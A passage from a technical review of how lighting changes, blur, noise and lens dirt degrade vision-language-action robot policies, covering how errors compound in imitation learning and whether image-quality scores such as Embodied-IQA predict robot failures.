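Both November studies tested Diffusion Policy. On Cowling's arm, it succeeded six times out of ten in normal light and seven times out of ten with 91 per cent less light in the room. In the locked-exposure test, it lost most of its successes after a smaller change. Converting the drops in lightness with Cowling's method suggests that the cameras received roughly 50 to 60 per cent less light.

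Automatic exposure is the obvious explanation, but the tests also used different robots, tasks and lamps. Light from one side might have caused some of the harm even with automatic exposure. Running one policy on one robot in the same dim room, first with locked exposure and then with automatic exposure, would show how much the automatic adjustment contributes.

### Lights off, dimmed lights and an extra lamp

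More extreme light also causes large losses. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GenPA*, had a robot arm unplug a USB connector and insert it into another port. In one condition they switched off the room lights and lit the scene only with the LED of a phone. Each policy made 50 attempts in each condition, so the margins of error are much smaller than in a ten-attempt test. The researchers had also tested policies of the same four types under LIBERO-Plus's simulated lighting changes. These are the success rates in per cent:

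| Policy | Simulated lighting changes | USB task, normal light | USB task, phone light |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.7 | 74 | 24 |
| Fast-WAM | 97.1 | 68 | 18 |
| ImageWAM | 97.6 | 92 | 38 |
| GenPA | 98.0 | 92 | 52 |

All four policies had nearly perfect scores under the simulated changes but lost at least 40 points under the phone's LED. The simulated and physical tests involved separate training and different tasks, and the physical task, plugging in a connector, leaves little room for error. A single small lamp is also harsher than most changes in LIBERO-Plus. Even so, the comparison suggests that a high simulated lighting score does not prove a robot can work in poor light. Clutter was much less of a problem on the same task. π0.5 succeeded 76 per cent of the time with extra objects in view, about the same as without them.

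Deng and colleagues describe the robot and the lighting but do not mention the cameras' exposure settings. If exposure was automatic, this test would show that automatic exposure cannot keep a policy working in near-darkness. If it was locked, parts of the images may have been black.

Both extra light and dim light can make a robot perform worse. Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, tested three image encoders on a robot with two five-fingered hands. The robot had to turn on a lamp by its chain, dispense soap and fold a pair of shorts, with 12 attempts per task. One condition added a bulb that cast shadows across the table, and another dimmed the normal lights. Their own encoder, CAIP, had learned to match pictures with the hand movements that followed them. With CAIP, the average score fell from 81 per cent to 51 per cent with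 the extra bulb and 43 per cent in dim light.

With an older encoder called MVP, the average score fell from 52 per cent to 6 per cent with the extra bulb and 17 per cent in dim light. Most of the loss with the bulb on came from the soap task, where the score dropped from 94 to 8 per cent. New shadows or changed contrast probably caused these failures, which cannot have been due to too little light because the bulb made the scene brighter. Some tasks gave partial credit, so the scores overstate how often the robot finished the whole job.

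A fourth study, *ROBOSNAP* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026), found a much smaller effect. After fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations per task, π0.5 attempted ten tasks on a physical robot, 30 times each in every condition. Its average success rate was 32.7 per cent normally and 26.3 per cent under changed light. The margin of error on this drop is about 7 points, so the change in light may have done no harm. Other changes lowered the rate much further, to 16.7 per cent when objects were up to 10 centimetres from their usual places, 13.3 per cent when the camera moved, and 5.7 per cent when the arm started in a different pose. Camera position and starting pose were also the two most harmful changes in LIBERO-Plus.

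Light can be anything from a minor nuisance to the main cause of failure, depending on how much it changes, how the camera responds and how precise the task is. To test lighting usefully, a robot maker should record the lux level and the camera images, and compare those images with the training images. Cowling recommends this, as well as keeping the camera settings the same between training and use.

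### Gaps in the hardware evidence

Evidence from physical robots that distorted images hurt performance is strongest for large changes in light, physical obstruction of the lens and noise added by software. All three reduce performance by more than chance would explain, and each has affected several policies. Defocus blur also has a clear effect, although a smaller one than simulations suggest.

The evidence on noise and blur is weaker than it may seem, because Fu and colleagues created both with software. Lee and colleagues and *SGMR* also used software to create blur. None of these tests measures the harm from the grain that a real sensor produces in the dark, or from the blur that appears when an arm moves too fast for the camera's exposure time. The lighting studies did not separate these effects from those of darkness and shadows.

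None of the studies described here deliberately tested glare, flicker or rain. Glare may have occurred by accident, for example when a phone's LED shone on a metal USB connector. Cowling lists glare, flicker, hard shadows and light brighter than in training as untested. Flicker could matter most for cameras with a short locked exposure. Yang, Wu and colleagues used an exposure of 2.6 milliseconds, which captures only about a quarter of the 10-millisecond cycle of a lamp on a 50 Hz supply.

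None of these studies tested months of lens wear. Fresh oil distorts the image suddenly, but dust, cleaning scratches and hardened grease build up so slowly that an owner may not notice the robot's performance declining. Detecting a fall in success rate from 95 to 85 per cent with reasonable confidence takes about 140 attempts with a new lens and 140 with the worn one. That many attempts would be tedious in a laboratory, but a factory robot working at the pace of the BMW pilot handles 140 parts in about two hours. Its owner could compare the old lens with a clean one during an afternoon's normal work.

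## Why does a distorted image lead to a failed task?

A distorted image usually makes a robot fail by starting a chain of errors. The policy interprets the scene incorrectly and outputs a slightly wrong movement, which moves the robot to a position not covered by the training data. The next image is harder to interpret because it has the same distortion and also shows an unfamiliar view. Whether the task fails depends on how fast these errors grow and whether the robot can still undo them.

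### From altered pixels to a wrong movement

Suppose that grease on the lens of a fixed camera blurs the left edge of a cup. In the notation of Fu and colleagues, the damage passes through the encoder E, the projector φ and the language model π to the action a′:

I′ → X′ = E(I′) → Z′ = φ(X′) → a′ = π(Z′, T)

The encoder combines information from different patches, so a grease smear over one patch can also change the features of clean patches nearby. If the policy then locates the cup 1 centimetre too far to the left, the arm moves accurately to the wrong place. The next image is also smeared, and it shows the hand in a position that the demonstrations did not include.

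Damage to a model's features does not always spoil its movements. Strong changes in brightness had no measurable effect on π0.5's success in simulation, whatever they did to its features. The effect of an error also depends on which movement is wrong. An error of a millimetre is harmless during most of a reach, but the gripper has only two settings, open and closed, so a small change in the features can close the fingers before they surround the cup.

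Separate evidence supports the later steps in the chain. *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 disturbances to actions, instructions, surroundings and observations, and found that policies were most fragile when the actions were disturbed. This is consistent with the idea that a bad image does harm through the movement it causes, although the ranking depends on how strong each disturbance was. Fei and colleagues changed the arm's starting pose and found that unfamiliar positions are harmful even when the images are sharp. A one-centimetre drift is a smaller change than many of those poses, so it should usually do less harm.

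### The projector as a possible weak point

Fu and colleagues distorted the images and compared how consistent a policy's features remained at successive stages. They concluded that much of the degradation appeared to come from the projector. In slides for the machine-learning conference ICML, they are less cautious and call the projector "a key source of robustness degradation".

Fu and colleagues' main supporting evidence is that a new projector helped. Over all four LIBERO suites and severity levels 3 to 5, VLA-Adapter averaged 58.5 per cent success with its ordinary projector and 79.1 per cent with the IB-Adapter, the filtering projector in StableVLA. This is good evidence that the projector is a useful place to remove damage, but the damage may have started earlier. Fu and colleagues describe ordinary projectors as "all-pass filters", which let useful information and noise through alike.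 By that description, the ordinary projector fails to remove damage that reaches it from the encoder.

Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, measured the stages separately in models that answer questions about pictures. They added noise, blur and snow to photographs from a standard collection, Pascal VOC, and tested how well the models recognised the objects. For the internal stages they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read the answer from a model's features. The table shows accuracy in per cent on clean and then distorted pictures:

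| Model | Encoder features | Projector output | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 98.0 → 95.2 | 99.0 → 95.4 | 38.0 → 38.2 |
| InstructBLIP | 98.0 → 95.3 | 98.6 → 95.9 | 70.0 → 69.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 96.8 → 90.8 | 95.8 → 89.3 | 90.2 → 87.4 |
| LLaVA-NEXT | 97.3 → 89.7 | 96.6 → 88.2 | 94.1 → 87.3 |

Most of the loss is already in the encoder's features, and the projector adds at most 0.8 percentage points. The two BLIP models lost less than the LLaVA models mostly because their encoders lost less, though Chandhok and colleagues consider the BLIP projectors more robust than the simpler ones in the LLaVA models.

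The written answers lost less accuracy than the internal features, but the language model did not necessarily repair the damage. In every row, the answers to distorted pictures are less accurate than the probes. Chandhok and colleagues suggest that the answers only appear robust because the models make poor use of their visual information to begin with. An answer chosen from a list can also hide damage. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model can keep the same answer while its support for that answer weakens. Such damage is more likely to show in a robot's movements, because even a small shift in a predicted position moves the hand.

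These results make the projector a less likely cause of the failures but don't rule it out. The probes used an average over all the patches in a picture, which discards much of the information about where things are, and a robot depends on that information. In a separate test with clean pictures, a probe on LLaVA-1.5's projector output correctly identified whether one object was above, below, left or right of another only 51 per cent of the time, while the model's written answers were right 63 per cent of the time. The language model receives the picture only through the projector, so the projector's output must have contained information that the probe missed. The projector could also alter features in a way that preserves the object's identity but causes errors in a language model trained on clean images.

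*Corrupted but Correct* (2026) examines adversarial images, which someone has altered deliberately to mislead a model, and places the decisive stage in the language model. At the projector's output, the target word fell in rank for all groups of images, by what the paper considers comparable amounts, and the outcome emerged around layers 15 to 18 of the language model's 28. However, the average shifts differed considerably, at 5.7 in one group and 3.6 in another. A linear probe on the projector's output could also separate susceptible from resistant images with a score of 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the outcome was therefore predictable before the language model ran.

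Most plausibly, distortion damages the encoder's output, an ordinary projector passes the damage on, and the later layers determine how much it changes the movement. However, only Fu and colleagues measured these stages in a robot policy. A better test would be to train probes to read the cup's position at each stage of such a policy, using clean and distorted images of the same scenes.

### How small errors accumulate

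A small loss of accuracy in each decision can become a large loss over a whole task. Suppose that a task needs 20 independent decisions and that one wrong decision ruins it. If each decision is right with probability p, the robot succeeds with probability p²⁰:

- At 99 per cent reliability, 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so it completes 82 per cent of tasks.
- At 95 per cent reliability, 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so it completes 36 per cent.

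A distortion that causes four more errors in every hundred decisions would be hard to notice in any single movement, but it would more than halve the success rate. This may partly explain why distorted images did the most harm on LIBERO's long tasks.

The calculation is too pessimistic if the robot can correct its mistakes, and too optimistic if one mistake makes the next more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the second case can get. Let ε be the average probability that the policy departs from the demonstrator's choice at any one step, measured along the demonstrator's own path. Count each bad step as a cost of at most 1. The argument then takes three steps:

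1. Over T steps, the probability of at least one departure is at most εT.
2. After a departure the policy may see only unfamiliar images and never recover, so one departure can cost up to T steps.
3. The expected extra cost is therefore at most εT × T = εT².

With ε = 0.01 and T = 20, the limit is 4 bad steps. Doubling the task to 40 steps raises the limit to 16. These are worst cases, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that some problems show this quadratic growth. For a robot with a dirty lens, ε has to be the error rate on dirty images, which may be several times the rate its developers measured on clean ones.

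Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The policy first learns from demonstrations. It then performs the task itself, and an expert supplies the right action for each situation the policy encounters. The developers add these corrections to the training data, retrain the policy and repeat the process, so that the policy learns what to do after its own mistakes.

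If ε is now the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, the expected extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the remaining cost if the expert takes over afterwards. If the expert can always recover within two steps, u is about 2 and the limit grows in proportion to εT. For 20 steps at ε = 0.01, it falls from 4 bad steps to 0.4. But if a mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the limit returns to εT², so training on corrections helps only when recovery is still possible.

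### Continuous movements and action chunks

The argument above treats each action as right or wrong, which suits a video game with a few buttons. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros. But a robot's hand never moves exactly as a demonstrator's did, so almost every movement would count as wrong. For a robot, how the size of the error changes from step to step matters more.

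A simple model is eₜ₊₁ = a·eₜ + d, where e is the distance from the intended path, d is the new error at each step, and a is the factor by which the old error grows or shrinks. If the robot starts on the path and d is 1 millimetre, the error after 20 steps is:

| Factor a | What happens to old errors | Error after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | The robot corrects a fifth of the error at each step | 5 mm |
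| 1.0 | Nothing corrects them | 20 mm |
| 1.2 | The policy's response makes them worse | 187 mm |

A distorted image raises *d* when the policy mislocates the cup, and raises *a* when the policy fails to detect that the hand has drifted or steers the hand the wrong way.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that errors can grow exponentially even in stable systems, where disturbances die out on their own. The result applies to policies that respond smoothly to the current situation and whose randomness, if any, doesn't depend on it. Demonstrations may not show how the machine reacts away from the demonstrated path, and a correction that steadies one machine can destabilise another. In a deliberately difficult simulation, doing nothing caused larger errors at first but eventually outperformed every learned policy,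 because those errors did not accumulate. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from a fixed set of ordinary demonstrations can rule out exponential growth. Sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid the problem.

Action chunks can also prevent this growth. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) showed that in a stable system, a policy that executes long enough chunks keeps its total error within a constant multiple of its error on the demonstrations, however long the task. A robot arm that receives target positions is usually stable in this sense, because its joint controllers pull it towards each target, but a humanoid balancing on one foot is not. For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend slightly disturbing the demonstrator's movements in some recordings, so that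 the data include recoveries.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) presents strong evidence against the usual explanation that chunks help because the policy makes fewer decisions. The researchers tested policies that make a new decision at every step but base it on an image from several steps earlier. On 90 LIBERO tasks, these delayed policies succeeded in 94.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 89.2 per cent for policies with chunks and 68.9 per cent for policies that used the current image for each single step. Delay helped less than chunks on a difficult tool-hanging task in another benchmark, where delayed policies succeeded in 51.6 per cent of attempts, policies with chunks in 75.2 per cent, and policies that used the current image in 28.0 per cent.

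According to Lazzati and colleagues, delay helps partly because an earlier image shows the robot before it has drifted as far, so the view is more familiar. In their worst case, error over H steps grows in proportion to 2ᴴ for a policy that acts on the current image, but at most in proportion to (k + 1)^(H/k) for one that uses chunks or delays of k steps. Over 20 steps with k = 10, these factors are about a million and 121. When commands give absolute positions, as with ALOHA, error can grow much more slowly, in proportion to H² without chunks and H²/k with them. Chunks and delays also help policies imitate human pauses, such as when a demonstrator's hand reaches a drawer handle, so not all of the improvement comes from smaller accumulated errors.

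It is unclear how much of this protection remains when images are bad, because these experiments did not deliberately distort them. If the blur began only when the arm sped up, an earlier image is a better guide than the current one. If the lens has been greasy since the start of the task, the earlier image is just as blurred, and a long chunk commits the robot to more actions based on it.

### When a second look helps

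Feedback can help a robot correct a poor first movement. If the hand approaches 2 centimetres to the left of the cup, the next image may show the gap, and the policy can steer the hand to the right. The cup is still standing, so the mistake delays the task only slightly, and u, in the terms used by Ross and colleagues, is small.

Taking another image helps most when the distortion changes between images. Suppose sensor noise gives each estimate of the cup's position a random error of about 5 millimetres. Averaging four independent estimates halves the typical error to 2.5 millimetres. But if a smear on the lens shifts every estimate 5 millimetres to the left, averaging doesn't reduce the error. Motion blur is often easier to avoid than either, because it disappears when the arm slows down.

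After contact, a robot often can't correct its error. A hand that knocks over a full cup can't put the water back, even if every later image is perfect. The stability that makes action chunks safe doesn't help either, because the controllers return the arm to its target but can't set the cup upright. A collision with a person is the most serious case. An error of 2 centimetres can therefore be harmless halfway through a reach but make the task fail at the end, when a wrist camera also has the least time to focus.

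Some tasks allow the robot to try again after a failed grasp. A gripper that closes on air can reopen, provided that the policy detects the failure. If the blurred image makes an empty gripper look full, the robot may continue to the shelf and try to place an object it isn't holding.

### Lost information and unfamiliar appearance

A policy can fail on a distorted image because the image no longer contains the information the policy needs, or because the information is there in a form the policy has not learned to use. Training can help the policy use information in an unfamiliar form, but no model can recover lost information from that image alone.

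Brightening an image can make it look unfamiliar to a policy or remove information the policy needs. If a cup has a pixel value of 100 and the table behind it 60, adding 50 to both gives 150 and 110. The edge of the cup is still visible, so a policy that fails on this image probably does so because it looks unfamiliar. Adding 200 would clip both values to 255, making the cup and the table the same colour. Many different scenes could have produced that image. A model can still estimate the cup's position from where cups usually stood in its training data, but it can't use the image to detect whether this one has moved.

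Comparing several policies on the same distortion helps to tell the two apart. These are success rates in per cent from Fu and colleagues' tests on LIBERO's Object suite at severity level 5:

| Policy | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 21.2 | 4.6 |
| π0.5 | 58.4 | 0.0 |
| VLA-Adapter | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| StableVLA | 64.8 | 2.4 |
| StableVLA, softmax variant | 83.0 | 20.2 |

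VLA-Adapter failed every time with noisy images, but the softmax variant, which uses a different filter in its projector, succeeded in 83 per cent of attempts. The noisy images must therefore have contained enough information for most of these tasks, and VLA-Adapter failed mainly because it did not use that information.

A policy's failure on blurred images doesn't prove that blur has removed the information it needs, even when several other policies fail too. The first five policies all scored below 5 per cent, which looks more like lost information, but the softmax variant still succeeded in a fifth of attempts, despite doing worse than StableVLA overall. In the Spatial suite, OpenVLA-OFT scored 46.6 per cent under the same blur, while π0.5 scored zero. Success is better evidence that enough information remains, although policies in LIBERO can get some help from memorised positions.

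Whether an image has lost too much detail also depends on the task. Blur that is equal in all directions spreads the edges of a cup but leaves its centre in roughly the same place. A policy trained on such images might still find the cup but not be able to tell which way its handle points. Knowing where the cup is would be enough to push it aside, but perhaps not to hang it on a hook. Diffusion Policy's failed grasps in the locked-exposure test fit this pattern.

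OpenVLA-OFT handled blur and fog better after training on varied images, which suggests that unfamiliar appearance causes a considerable share of failures. Guo and colleagues report that their robustness training improved π0's success rate on LIBERO by 12.6 percentage points across 17 disturbances, though many of these did not involve the image. When the image lacks information the robot needs, however, the robot has to get it from another source, such as an earlier image, a second camera, touch or a view from a different angle.

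It is harder to say which distortion caused a single failed attempt. *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?* (2026) describes a method for estimating this without running matched attempts with and without each distortion. A frozen image encoder, SigLIP, processes each frame, and a separate linear detector for each type of distortion estimates whether that type is present. The method describes the scene separately, using features from which it has tried to remove traces of distortion. A robot maker could use the estimates to decide whether to collect blurred training images or buy a better lens, but would still have to check the estimates by repeating some of the failed tasks without the distortion.

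## Can an image-quality score show what a robot can use?

Repeating failed tasks without the distortion is slow, and it can only explain a failure afterwards. It would be more useful to have a score that shows, before the arm moves, whether an image is good enough. Image quality assessment (IQA) develops such scores, mostly for pictures that people will look at, and Li and colleagues built a large database to adapt its methods to robots. The resulting scores roughly indicate how much a distorted image changes a policy's output, but they are not accurate enough for deciding whether a robot should act on a particular image.

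### Scores with and without a clean image

A full-reference method compares a distorted image with a clean image of the same scene. A reduced-reference method uses only a few features of the clean image, and a no-reference method needs no clean image. Full-reference scores are useful in a laboratory, where researchers add the distortion themselves. A robot with a greasy lens has no clean image, so it needs a no-reference score.

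One of the simplest full-reference scores is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For an ordinary 8-bit picture it is:

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the average squared difference between the pixel values of the two images, and a higher PSNR means a closer match. Suppose a 224-by-224-pixel picture contains a cup that fills a 20-by-20-pixel area. Brightening every pixel by 20 gives an MSE of 400 and a PSNR of 22 decibels, and random noise with a standard deviation of 20 gives the same result. Painting over the cup with values that differ by 100 from the original gives an MSE of 80 and a PSNR of 29 decibels, so this picture scores best of the three even though the cup is no longer visible.

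Later methods are designed to match human judgement more closely. SSIM, for example, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of small areas. Many newer methods use a neural network trained on people's ratings of distorted pictures. Li and colleagues report that the scores from these newer methods have a correlation of nearly 0.9 with human opinion on the usual collections of such ratings.

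### Why human ratings can mislead a machine

People judge the quality of a whole photograph, but a machine's task may depend on only part of it. Wang, Zhang and Lin (2025), in *Image Quality Assessment for Machines*, tested this on 75 vision models that classify pictures or find and outline the objects in them. They made 250 distorted versions of each of 10,000 photographs, some with more damage to the main object and some with more damage to the background. The models' performance fell quickly as damage to the object increased, but only gradually as damage to the background did.

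They then compared the models' performance with seven existing quality scores, using rank correlation (SRCC), which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The best of the seven reached 0.39 for classifying pictures and about 0.53 for finding objects. A new score that Wang, Zhang and Lin trained on the machines' results reached 0.70 and 0.81. Human-oriented scores therefore give some indication of what a machine can use, but a score trained on machine results does so much better.

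### How Embodied-IQA scores an image

Li and colleagues' database, Embodied-IQA, extends this idea from recognising objects to moving a robot. Its 1,230 clean images come from seven robotics datasets and include real and simulated scenes. Five doctoral students wrote five tasks of increasing difficulty for each image, and a robotics engineer checked them. Fifteen VLAs and 15 vision-language models, which answer in text, attempted every task on the clean images and the 36,900 distorted ones.

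The score for a VLA depends on how much the distortion changes the seven numbers in its output:

1. The VLA receives the clean image and the task, and outputs a movement.
2. It receives the distorted image and the same task, and outputs another movement.
3. A program compares the two movements. For position it takes the distance between them, for rotation the cosine of the angle between the two rotation vectors, and for the gripper the absolute difference.
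4. The program scales each result to a range from 0 to 1, averages the three, and adds up the results for the five tasks. The maximum is 5.

The paper prints the outputs for one task in each of four examples, from which the middle columns of this table follow:

| Task | VLA | Severity level | Change in position | Cosine for rotation | Gripper | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the green cup | CogACT | 2 | 0.01 | 1.00 | Same | 4.93 |
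| Place the red block on the grey one | OpenVLA | 5 | 0.05 | 0.94 | Same | 4.52 |
| Pick up the black object | π0 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | Same | 2.98 |
| Place the pen on the right | Octo | 4 | 0.11 | −0.51 | Opposite | 2.47 |

Severity levels matched to human judgement can be a poor guide to how much a distortion affects a robot. The strongest distortion did little harm because it missed the objects on the table, while the weakest removed a small block of the picture that happened to contain the target.

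The rotation measure is a cosine, so it ignores the size of a rotation. In the second example, OpenVLA's main rotation fell by half, from 0.22 to 0.11, yet the cosine stayed at 0.94. The measure can also exaggerate trivial changes. If a policy outputs a turn of 0.01 radians one way on the clean image and 0.01 the other way on the distorted one, the cosine is −1, although the hand barely turns in either case. This exaggeration may partly explain why rotation appeared to suffer most from distortion, while the gripper output changed least.

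The vision-language models had to say what to do in about ten words, and a program compared the wording of their answers on clean and distorted images. Lens blur mainly affected these models, while multiplicative noise mainly affected the VLAs. A robot may therefore be unable to use an image that a model can describe correctly.

### How well existing methods predict the score

Li and colleagues tested 15 quality metrics against the VLAs' scores. They used five as they were, and trained the other ten on 80 per cent of the database before testing them on the rest. The table gives the rank correlations for some of them:

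| Metric | Needs a clean image | Trained on Embodied-IQA | Position | Rotation | Gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR | Yes | No | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| SSIM | Yes | No | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Q-Align | No | No | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| CLIPIQA | No | Yes | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| LPIPS | Yes | Yes | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| AHIQ | Yes | Yes | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| TOPIQ-FR | Yes | Yes | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
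| TOPIQ-NR | No | Yes | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

According to the paper's text, the full-reference metrics fall below 0.65 and the no-reference metrics below 0.6, but its table supports this only for rotation. LPIPS and CLIPIQA did poorly even after training. Li and colleagues say this is because most of the two metrics' parameters stay fixed at values suited to human vision.

TOPIQ-NR has the most practical value because a working robot could compute it without a clean image, and it did almost as well as the version that needs one. A correlation of 0.75 still leaves many errors. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a filter that rejected the tenth of images with the worst predicted scores would catch only a little over half of the tenth that changed the VLAs' output most.

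The result may also be too optimistic. The database contains 30 distorted versions of every clean image, and Li and colleagues do not say whether they kept all 30 together when they split the data into training and test sets. If versions of the same image were in both sets, a metric could have learned which scenes are sensitive to distortion and recognised them in the test. Wang, Zhang and Lin avoided this problem by splitting the original photographs first.

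### VLAs react differently to the same image

A single quality score for all robots makes sense only if the same images cause trouble for most policies. Li and colleagues report an average correlation between VLAs of about 0.25, but this is too high because it includes each model's perfect correlation with itself. Without those entries, the averages are 0.20 for position, 0.18 for rotation and 0.23 for the gripper. Many of the printed correlations are close to zero but none is negative, so they may be absolute values, in which case the real agreement is even lower.

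Low agreement between individual models doesn't make their average meaningless. With a typical correlation of r between two models, the average of k models should correlate with the average of k similar ones at about:

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For r = 0.20 and k = 15, this gives 0.79, so a metric can predict the average of 15 VLAs fairly well. But a robot runs one policy, and even a perfect measure of what the VLAs share would correlate with any one of them at only about √0.20, or 0.45. This is a strong reason to fit a quality score to the policy that will use it.

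The choice of models may have lowered the agreement. Eleven of the 15 are versions of OpenVLA or π0, and several of these were trained for a narrow set of tasks, such as folding towels on an ALOHA robot. Given a picture of a different robot and a different task, such a model may produce a poor movement even from the clean image. If it does, its reaction to distortion is a poor measure of image quality. Wang, Zhang and Lin found much better agreement among recognition models. When they randomly divided the models into two groups, the groups' average scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.96, though averages over many models agree better than single models do.

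### From predicted movements to a physical arm

To check whether the scores matter in practice, Li and colleagues ran five VLAs on a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints. Each VLA attempted ten simple tasks under each of 30 types of distortion, for a total of 1,500 trials. A success scored 100 points. After a failure, the researchers deducted one point for every centimetre between where the arm stopped and where it had stopped with the clean image. If the arm hit the table or a wall, the trial scored zero.

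This scale gives a near miss almost the same score as a success. A gripper that closes 3 centimetres away from a block has failed, but the trial still scores 97. A collision deducts 100 points, so the average score for a distortion depends mostly on how often it makes the arm hit something. Collision frequency is worth measuring, but it is different from the success rate.

Li and colleagues averaged the physical scores for each type of distortion and compared the 30 averages with those from the models. The rank correlation was 0.67 for the VLAs and 0.45 for the vision-language models. With only 30 points, both figures are uncertain. A standard approximation first converts the correlation r to a value z, whose margin of error depends only on the number of points n:

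z = ½·ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)), with a 95 per cent margin of about 1.96 / √(n − 3)

For r = 0.67 and n = 30, z is 0.81 and the margin is 0.38, which converts back to a range of correlations from about 0.4 to 0.8. For the vision-language models, the range is about 0.1 to 0.7. A VLA's output is plausibly a better guide to what the arm will do than a sentence about the scene, but the ranges overlap too much for this test to establish it.

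Averaging also hides the differences between images. A filter has to predict whether the robot will fail with the picture it has just taken, but a correlation over 30 averages indicates only which types of distortion tend to be harmful.

### Agreement with the clean image is not success

The main weakness of the Embodied-IQA score is that it treats a VLA's output on the clean image as correct. Suppose a policy always reaches 5 centimetres to the left of the cup. If it does the same when the lens is dirty, the distorted image gets the highest score, although the robot never picks up the cup. If another policy approaches the cup from the other side when the image is blurred, that image loses points even if the robot still grasps the cup.

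Wang, Zhang and Lin separate these two properties in their work on recognition. If m(x) is a model's output on the clean image, m(x′) its output on the distorted one and g(x) the correct answer, they define:

- Consistency: how well m(x′) agrees with m(x).
- Accuracy: how well m(x′) agrees with g(x).

With mild distortion, the models' consistency was higher than their accuracy, because they often repeated the mistakes they had made on the clean picture. The gap narrowed as the distortion grew stronger. A robot's image filter has to work mainly on mild and moderate distortion, since a completely black image is easy to reject. Consistency is a less reliable substitute for accuracy in that range.

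A correct answer is harder to define for a robot than for a recognition program, because a robot can grasp a cup with many different movements. The Embodied-IQA score also compares only single outputs, so it doesn't distinguish an error that the robot corrects after its next image from one that knocks over the cup.

### The earlier EPD study and the disagreement over noise

Members of the same group had already tried scoring whole tasks. *Embodied Image Quality Assessment for Robotic Intelligence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Embodied Preference Database (EPD), in which a simulated arm pushes or picks up a box. The policies controlling the arm had learned by trial and error and received images of only 128 by 128 pixels. The researchers tested 25 distortions at five levels in 100 starting scenes, or 12,500 cases. The distortion stayed the same for all 50 steps of an attempt,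 and the image's score was the average reward the simulator gave for progress. This score is closer to task success than a comparison of single outputs is.

Noise did the least harm, with an average score of 2.61 out of 5, and colour distortion did the most, with 2.35. The difference is small, and only the colour result was consistent across policies. In a separate comparison, colour distortion was the most harmful group for five of the six policies, but noise was the least harmful for only two. The finding that weak blur is harmless may be an artefact. The weakest Gaussian blur, the weakest motion blur, one saturation change and one brightness shift all have exactly the same average and spread, which suggests the software left those images unchanged.

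Fifteen people also rated the EPD images, and their ratings correlated only weakly with the robot's scores (0.13 to 0.21). Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence of a gap between human and robot vision. But random variation in the robot's scores may explain part of the weak correlation, since the results for pushing and picking also correlated poorly with each other.

Zhang and colleagues found that compression and darkening disturbed a picking task on a physical UR5 arm more than noise did. They compared the arm's final position with the position where a human expert had succeeded, and they give illustrated examples, not success rates. By contrast, noise did more harm than blur on the robot that Fu and colleagues tested.

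Several differences could explain the disagreement:

- The policies differ. A small network trained in one simulated scene may rely on colour and rough shapes, which noise leaves largely intact, while a VLA with a large image encoder may rely on finer features.
- The measures differ. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a noisy image moved the arm's final position by 0.8 centimetres. That is a small distance, but it could be enough to ruin a precise grasp, which a success rate would count as a complete failure.
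- The strength of the noise differs. People notice noise easily, so a scale that matches distortions by how bad they look may contain too little noise to trouble a robot.
- The image size matters. If software adds noise to a picture 640 pixels wide and then shrinks it to 224, each new pixel averages about eight old ones, which cuts independent noise to roughly a third.

Fu and colleagues provide the better evidence for current VLAs because they counted completed tasks over many attempts. Li and colleagues' finding about multiplicative noise contradicts the general claim in their introduction that noise and compression bother people but do not affect machines' tasks. The VLAs were highly sensitive to the distortions called "maximum brighten" and "minimum darken", but hardly reacted to changes in average brightness.

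### Newer scores and what a filter would need

A more recent score uses the policy's internal features. *Distortion-Resilient Robotic Imitation Learning for Autonomous Cable Routing* (Wang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that threads a cable through three clips, using two wrist cameras and sometimes a side camera. The score is the distance between the policy's features for the clean images and its features for the distorted ones, with one score for all cameras together. A no-reference network predicted this distance with a rank correlation of 0.96 for choosing the next skill and 0.92 for the movements.

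These correlations are higher than those for Embodied-IQA partly because the target is easier to predict. Even PSNR reached 0.82 and 0.77 here. The feature distance comes from one policy, one task and five types of distortion. It can grow steadily with the amount of damage even when the policy's decision stays the same. When Wang, Ou and colleagues sorted their test images into five groups by quality, the policy chose the right skill more often in the worst group than in the second worst, and its movements were better in the second-best group than in the best. The team therefore used quality to give some examples more weight during training instead of rejecting poor images.

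Another approach, *ML-CLIPSim* (2026), compares image features across multiple layers. It defines quality for machines as how well an image preserves the visual evidence behind stable and reliable predictions. This is a better aim than making images look pleasant, but the score compares a distorted image with its reference, so it suits the design of compression methods more than a robot at work.

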